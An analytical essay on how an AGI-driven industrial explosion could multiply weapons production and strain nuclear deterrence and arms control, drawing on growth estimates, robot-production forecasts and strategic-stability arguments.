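A company that buys twice as many machines without hiring more workers will soon have idle machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI as capable as skilled workers, controlling dexterous robots, would change this. Robots could mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots and build the factories and power stations that those robots need. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

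Much faster industrial growth would not require a stream of new inventions. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, finds that even a simple growth model predicts explosive growth once AI can replace workers, because investment can then add to the workforce. If an AI system that does one person's work costs c dollars, investing I dollars adds I/c workers, so halving the cost doubles the number added.

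MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy case in which automated factories can build copies of themselves in two years. If three-quarters of the factories do so while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows 1.75 times every two years. The doubling time is

2 × ln 2 / ln 1.75 ≈ 2.5 years.

A thousandfold rise takes almost ten doublings, or about 25 years.

They also suggest that doubling might take only six months. A robot that works around the clock could do the work of five people earning $50,000 a year each. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in less than six months, and its earnings could then buy a second robot. But this calculation values the work at today's wages. If robots became so common that each robot's work earned only $50,000 a year, it would take four years to pay for itself, unless robots became cheaper too.

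In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates growth from what industries need from one another, rather than from wages. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and the equipment and buildings it holds. He adds the robots and chips needed to replace workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand. At that rate, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

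The table compares these rates. The last column shows how many times larger a state's industry would be than an otherwise equal rival's if both grew at the same rate but the state started two years earlier.

| Case | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | Advantage from a two-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 3% a year | 23 years | 234 years | 1.06 times |
| Toy case with automated factories | 2.5 years | 25 years | 1.75 times |
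| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 17 years | 2.3 times |
| Binder, maximum growth | 1 year | 10 years | 4 times |
| Robots that pay for themselves in six months | 6 months | 5 years | 16 times |

### What could slow the growth

All the fast cases depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to it. Many economists doubt that AI will transform growth. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1 percent to American GDP over a decade, but objects that this estimate essentially holds AI at its 2023 abilities.

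Factories and parts would also limit growth in the early years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In its calculation, each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, a type of gearbox, and the world makes about three million reducers a year. That limits output to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if reducers are used for nothing else. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

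If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. They assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots building robots, so their forecast covers the years before compounding growth would begin and does not contradict Binder's. Binder also expects a slow start, in which electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubled every year, a thousandfold rise would take about 14 years, instead of the ten it would take with yearly doubling from the start.

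Growth could also stall if people still had to do some of the work. Binder calculates that if robots could do all but one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. If it couldn't, production would stall at 20 times its original level, a fiftieth of what a thousandfold rise would bring.

Energy is a harder limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy use at about 0.01 percent of the sunlight reaching the earth, so an economy a thousand times larger would use the equivalent of 10 percent at today's efficiency. They calculate that the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans could supply a hundred times today's energy use, so a thousandfold increase might need up to a fifth of the oceans. Fusion plants could produce the energy instead, but their waste heat would warm the planet by roughly 8 °C.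 An economy that large would probably have to use energy much more efficiently or move much of its industry into space.

### From more output to more weapons

The number of warheads would grow in proportion to the economy only if weapons kept their share of output, no essential input ran short and governments wanted the extra weapons. The table starts with today's stockpile of 9,745 warheads and assumes the economy grows a thousandfold, then changes one assumption at a time.

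| Change in assumptions | Warheads |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7 million |
| Weapons' share of output falls to a tenth | 970,000 |
| Nobody makes more fissile material | Under 120,000 |
| Governments want only twice as many as now | 19,500 |

The share of output going to weapons could also rise. If the United States raised nuclear spending to 25 times its present share of GDP, as in Shulman's scenario, the economy would have to grow only 40-fold to pay for a thousand times as many warheads. That would take 13 years in the toy case, or a little over five if output doubled every year. War can raise the share quickly. Denain and Rivière found that American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, as car factories switched to military vehicles. That pace would give a thousandfold rise in less than five years, but no economy could sustain it for long unless its total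 output grew too.

A state might end up with more weapons by building factories first. Suppose one state in the toy case spends 5 percent of its output on weapons for 20 years and cuts its spending on new factories by the same amount. Another builds no weapons for 18 years, then spends its whole factory-building budget on weapons. After 20 years, the second state has eight times as many weapons as the first. For the first 18 years, a rival that counted only weapons would think the second state harmless.

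Fissile material would limit the number of warheads only if reactors and enrichment plants grew more slowly than other industries. At 8 kilograms each, 9.7 million warheads would need about 78,000 tonnes of plutonium. A reactor makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so the world's present power reactors would take about 180 years to produce that much, even if they did nothing else. A thousand times as many reactors could produce it in about two months. Better AI alone would not remove this limit, because *AI and Cheap Weapons* points out that free technical advice doesn't eliminate the cost of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing.

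Small drones don't have this limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, and they think it could make 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged, but that a billion a year would be hard to reach by then. At a billion a year, it would take less than four years to make the 3.6 billion drones needed to match the direct deaths in the largest Rutgers war, compared with about 360 years at Ukraine's present rate. Most of those drones would still lack the range to reach another country's cities.

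A state's own economic growth does not by itself give it a reason to want more weapons, but a rival's growth might, because the rival could build stronger defences. If those defences stopped 99.9 percent of warheads, the state would need 200,000 warheads able to survive a first strike in order to deliver 200. Restraint since the Cold War is therefore only modest evidence that governments would show restraint if rivals could expand much faster.

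Even if all three assumptions held, a thousand times as many warheads could not kill a thousand times as many people. In the largest war in the Rutgers simulations, about 5.7 billion of the model's 6.7 billion people either die directly or have no food after two years. More warheads could kill at most another billion, although humanity's survival would depend on those people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes catastrophic nuclear winter as unlikely with today's arsenals but much more likely with far larger ones. This understates the risk from today's arsenals if thousands of warheads hit cities, and adding warheads stops making nuclear winter much more likely once few cities are left to burn.

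Growth could also increase destructive power through new kinds of weapon. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. States achieved this by inventing and mass-producing nuclear weapons. No plausible expansion of TNT production after 1925 would have had the same effect.

### Atomically precise manufacturing

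Atomically precise manufacturing is a proposed technology for building objects by guiding molecules into exact positions. In principle, a machine using it could make almost any stable structure from common materials, including a copy of itself. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes an industrial explosion in three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and factories reproduce without human workers, and the third is atomically precise manufacturing.

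Aird and Aldred rate the technology as unlikely to be developed in the coming decades, but highly important for nuclear risk if it is. They think it could let states build thousands or even millions of warheads quickly and cheaply, and could let small groups or individuals obtain nuclear weapons. Even expecting the technology could destabilise an arms race, because each state would fear that another would get it first.

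People disagree about whether the technology is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to living things, which build complex structures from molecules. Fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week, and at one doubling a week, a thousandfold rise would take ten weeks. They use this to show what might be physically possible, not as a forecast. Biology is good evidence that molecular machines can build proteins and cells, but much weaker evidence that they could build a missile. Aird and Aldred quote a review by the funder Open Philanthropy, which found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible or when it might arrive. The experts it consulted thought a sudden advance was very unlikely to surprise a close observer, unless a government pursued one in secret.

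The technology would have another limit for nuclear weapons, because arranging atoms does not turn one element into another. A state would still need uranium, and reactors to make plutonium. Cheap centrifuges would make enrichment much easier, which would matter most for a state or group that had uranium but little industry. Nearly all the materials for drones are common, so the technology could increase their numbers far more.

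### How a short lead becomes a large one

At ordinary growth rates, a state that starts two years before its rival produces about 6 percent more. If output doubles every year, the same head start gives it four times its rival's production, as Binder points out. Income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. With output doubling every year, a head start of 2.3 years would widen a gap by the same factor of five. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House asks whether AI could cause a second divergence like that of the Industrial Revolution, and says the administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI.

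The ratio between two states' economies stays the same if both grow at the same constant rate, but it grows if one state is ahead and growth keeps accelerating. Suppose an economy's first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and the next three months. If one state follows this path a year ahead of its rival, its economy is 1.4 times as large as the rival's after two years, and nearly five times as large after three years and nine months.

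Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* uses this reasoning to ask whether a leading country could gain overwhelming power without fighting. It concludes that the leader could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard. The paper sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, which is the main question for strategic stability.

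A state can also grow faster by reinvesting more of its output. In the toy case, if two states start with the same number of factories, and one uses 75 percent of them to build more factories while the other uses 50 percent, the first has about 2.2 times as many after ten years and 4.7 times as many after 20. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments might grow faster because they could force their people to consume less or ignore environmental rules. Binder expects competition to push other governments and companies to reinvest most of their output too, which would narrow the gap.

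More production would not automatically give the leader military control. Forethought suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. About 30 years of improvements made American submarine warheads far more dangerous to silos, but submarines at sea remained hard to find, and a few can carry enough warheads to ruin a country. If submarines stay hard to find, a poorer nuclear power could still deter a much richer one. A technological lead would matter more for conventional war and for states without nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode "AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)".

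### Reasons to strike before falling behind

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways rapid growth could cause one. The leading state might attack a rival that was about to overtake it, as the United States might if China began to pull ahead. Or a state might attack because it expected its rival to develop a missile defence good enough to make retaliation useless.

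Leaders would have to weigh the danger of striking against the danger of waiting, as in RAND's objection to minimum deterrence. Here, the danger of waiting is what the rival might do once it was stronger. Between nuclear powers, striking now may lead to the destruction of most large cities, so even a severe loss of influence would rarely justify an attack. An attack is more likely if leaders expect the rival to conquer them, or if they think they could win with few losses, for instance by destroying the rival's chip factories or power stations without provoking a nuclear response. Faster growth could make waiting look much more dangerous within a few years, leaving less time to learn what the rival intends.

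An industrial explosion might create many opportunities for a leading state to use its military advantage against a rival. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, predicts that new weapons and defences will repeatedly upset deterrence, with growth possibly reaching tens of percent a year. After a decade, a state growing at 30 percent a year would be about ten times as large as a rival that started equal and grew at 3 percent. History offers some reassurance. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and the Soviet Union did not destroy China's small arsenal in 1969. But restraint in two or three past crises is weak evidence that states would get through a long series of them.

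Leaders would also have less time to decide. If technology advanced ten times as fast but people made decisions no faster, governments would face decisions as important as those of the Cuban missile crisis much more often. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the crisis sped up tenfold. It would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

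### Ceilings that production outruns

A limit on existing weapons gives little protection if a state can very quickly replace those weapons or build more than the limit allows. At the planned American rate of 80 new cores a year, making cores for the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side would take more than 19 years. At a thousand times that rate, it would take about a week. Even if inspectors found that a state had fully complied, their finding could be out of date within days.

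If industry grew much faster, arms control would have to cover production as well as weapons. For nuclear weapons, the best places to start would be reactors and enrichment plants, because they are large and every new warhead would depend on their material once existing stocks ran out. Drone factories would be much harder to limit, since they could look like any other electronics plant. A ceiling on the whole automated economy would be simpler to define but would mean giving up enormous wealth. Binder thinks it would eventually fail because some country would be tempted to break it.

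Slowing the growth might help, but only if the slowdown was large. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, describe a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development. They write that the proposal would still involve economic growth "roughly doubling every year". If that means output doubles yearly, the world would have about a thousand times as much industry by the time a ten-year treaty signed at the start expired.

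### Cheaper protection and richer states

Growth would also make protection easier to afford. Feeding eight billion people on grain for five years would take about nine billion tonnes, or three times the world's current annual cereal harvest. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about 2 percent of one year's world output, excluding storage. In an economy ten times as large, it would cost 0.2 percent. Such reserves could prevent most famine deaths in countries not involved in a nuclear war, without making any country's missiles easier to destroy.

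Other kinds of protection might worsen a crisis. If one state could shelter its whole population, its rivals would have the same reasons to strike early or build more warheads as they would if it had an effective missile defence. Protection is safer when rivals get it at about the same time, or when it mainly helps countries that are not fighting. The outcome of competition between cheaper drones and cheaper interceptors is harder to predict, because very large numbers may favour the defence only when it can cover every target.

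AI might make arms agreements easier to check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI negotiators could share secrets with each other, report only the deal they reached and forget the rest. Inspectors could use AI in the same way to examine confidential factory records and reveal only whether a state had kept to its limits. But both governments would first have to trust the software and the records, and each would have strong reasons to suspect the other of tampering.

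Richer states may also be more careful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites evidence that as incomes rise, societies spend more on safety and become less likely to go to war. The argument is that people with comfortable lives have more to lose and gain less from taking other people's wealth. But rich states don't always protect their people. Switzerland has shelter places for nearly its whole population, while the United States, which could also afford them, has never built public shelters on that scale.

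Abundance would do least to prevent wars over power. A state that could double its own output in a year would have little economic reason to seize a neighbour's factories, but it might still fight to stop a rival from gaining permanent control over it, or to claim energy sites and resources in space before others did. Sharing the gains widely would weaken those motives, especially if governments agreed how to share them before anyone knew who would be ahead.
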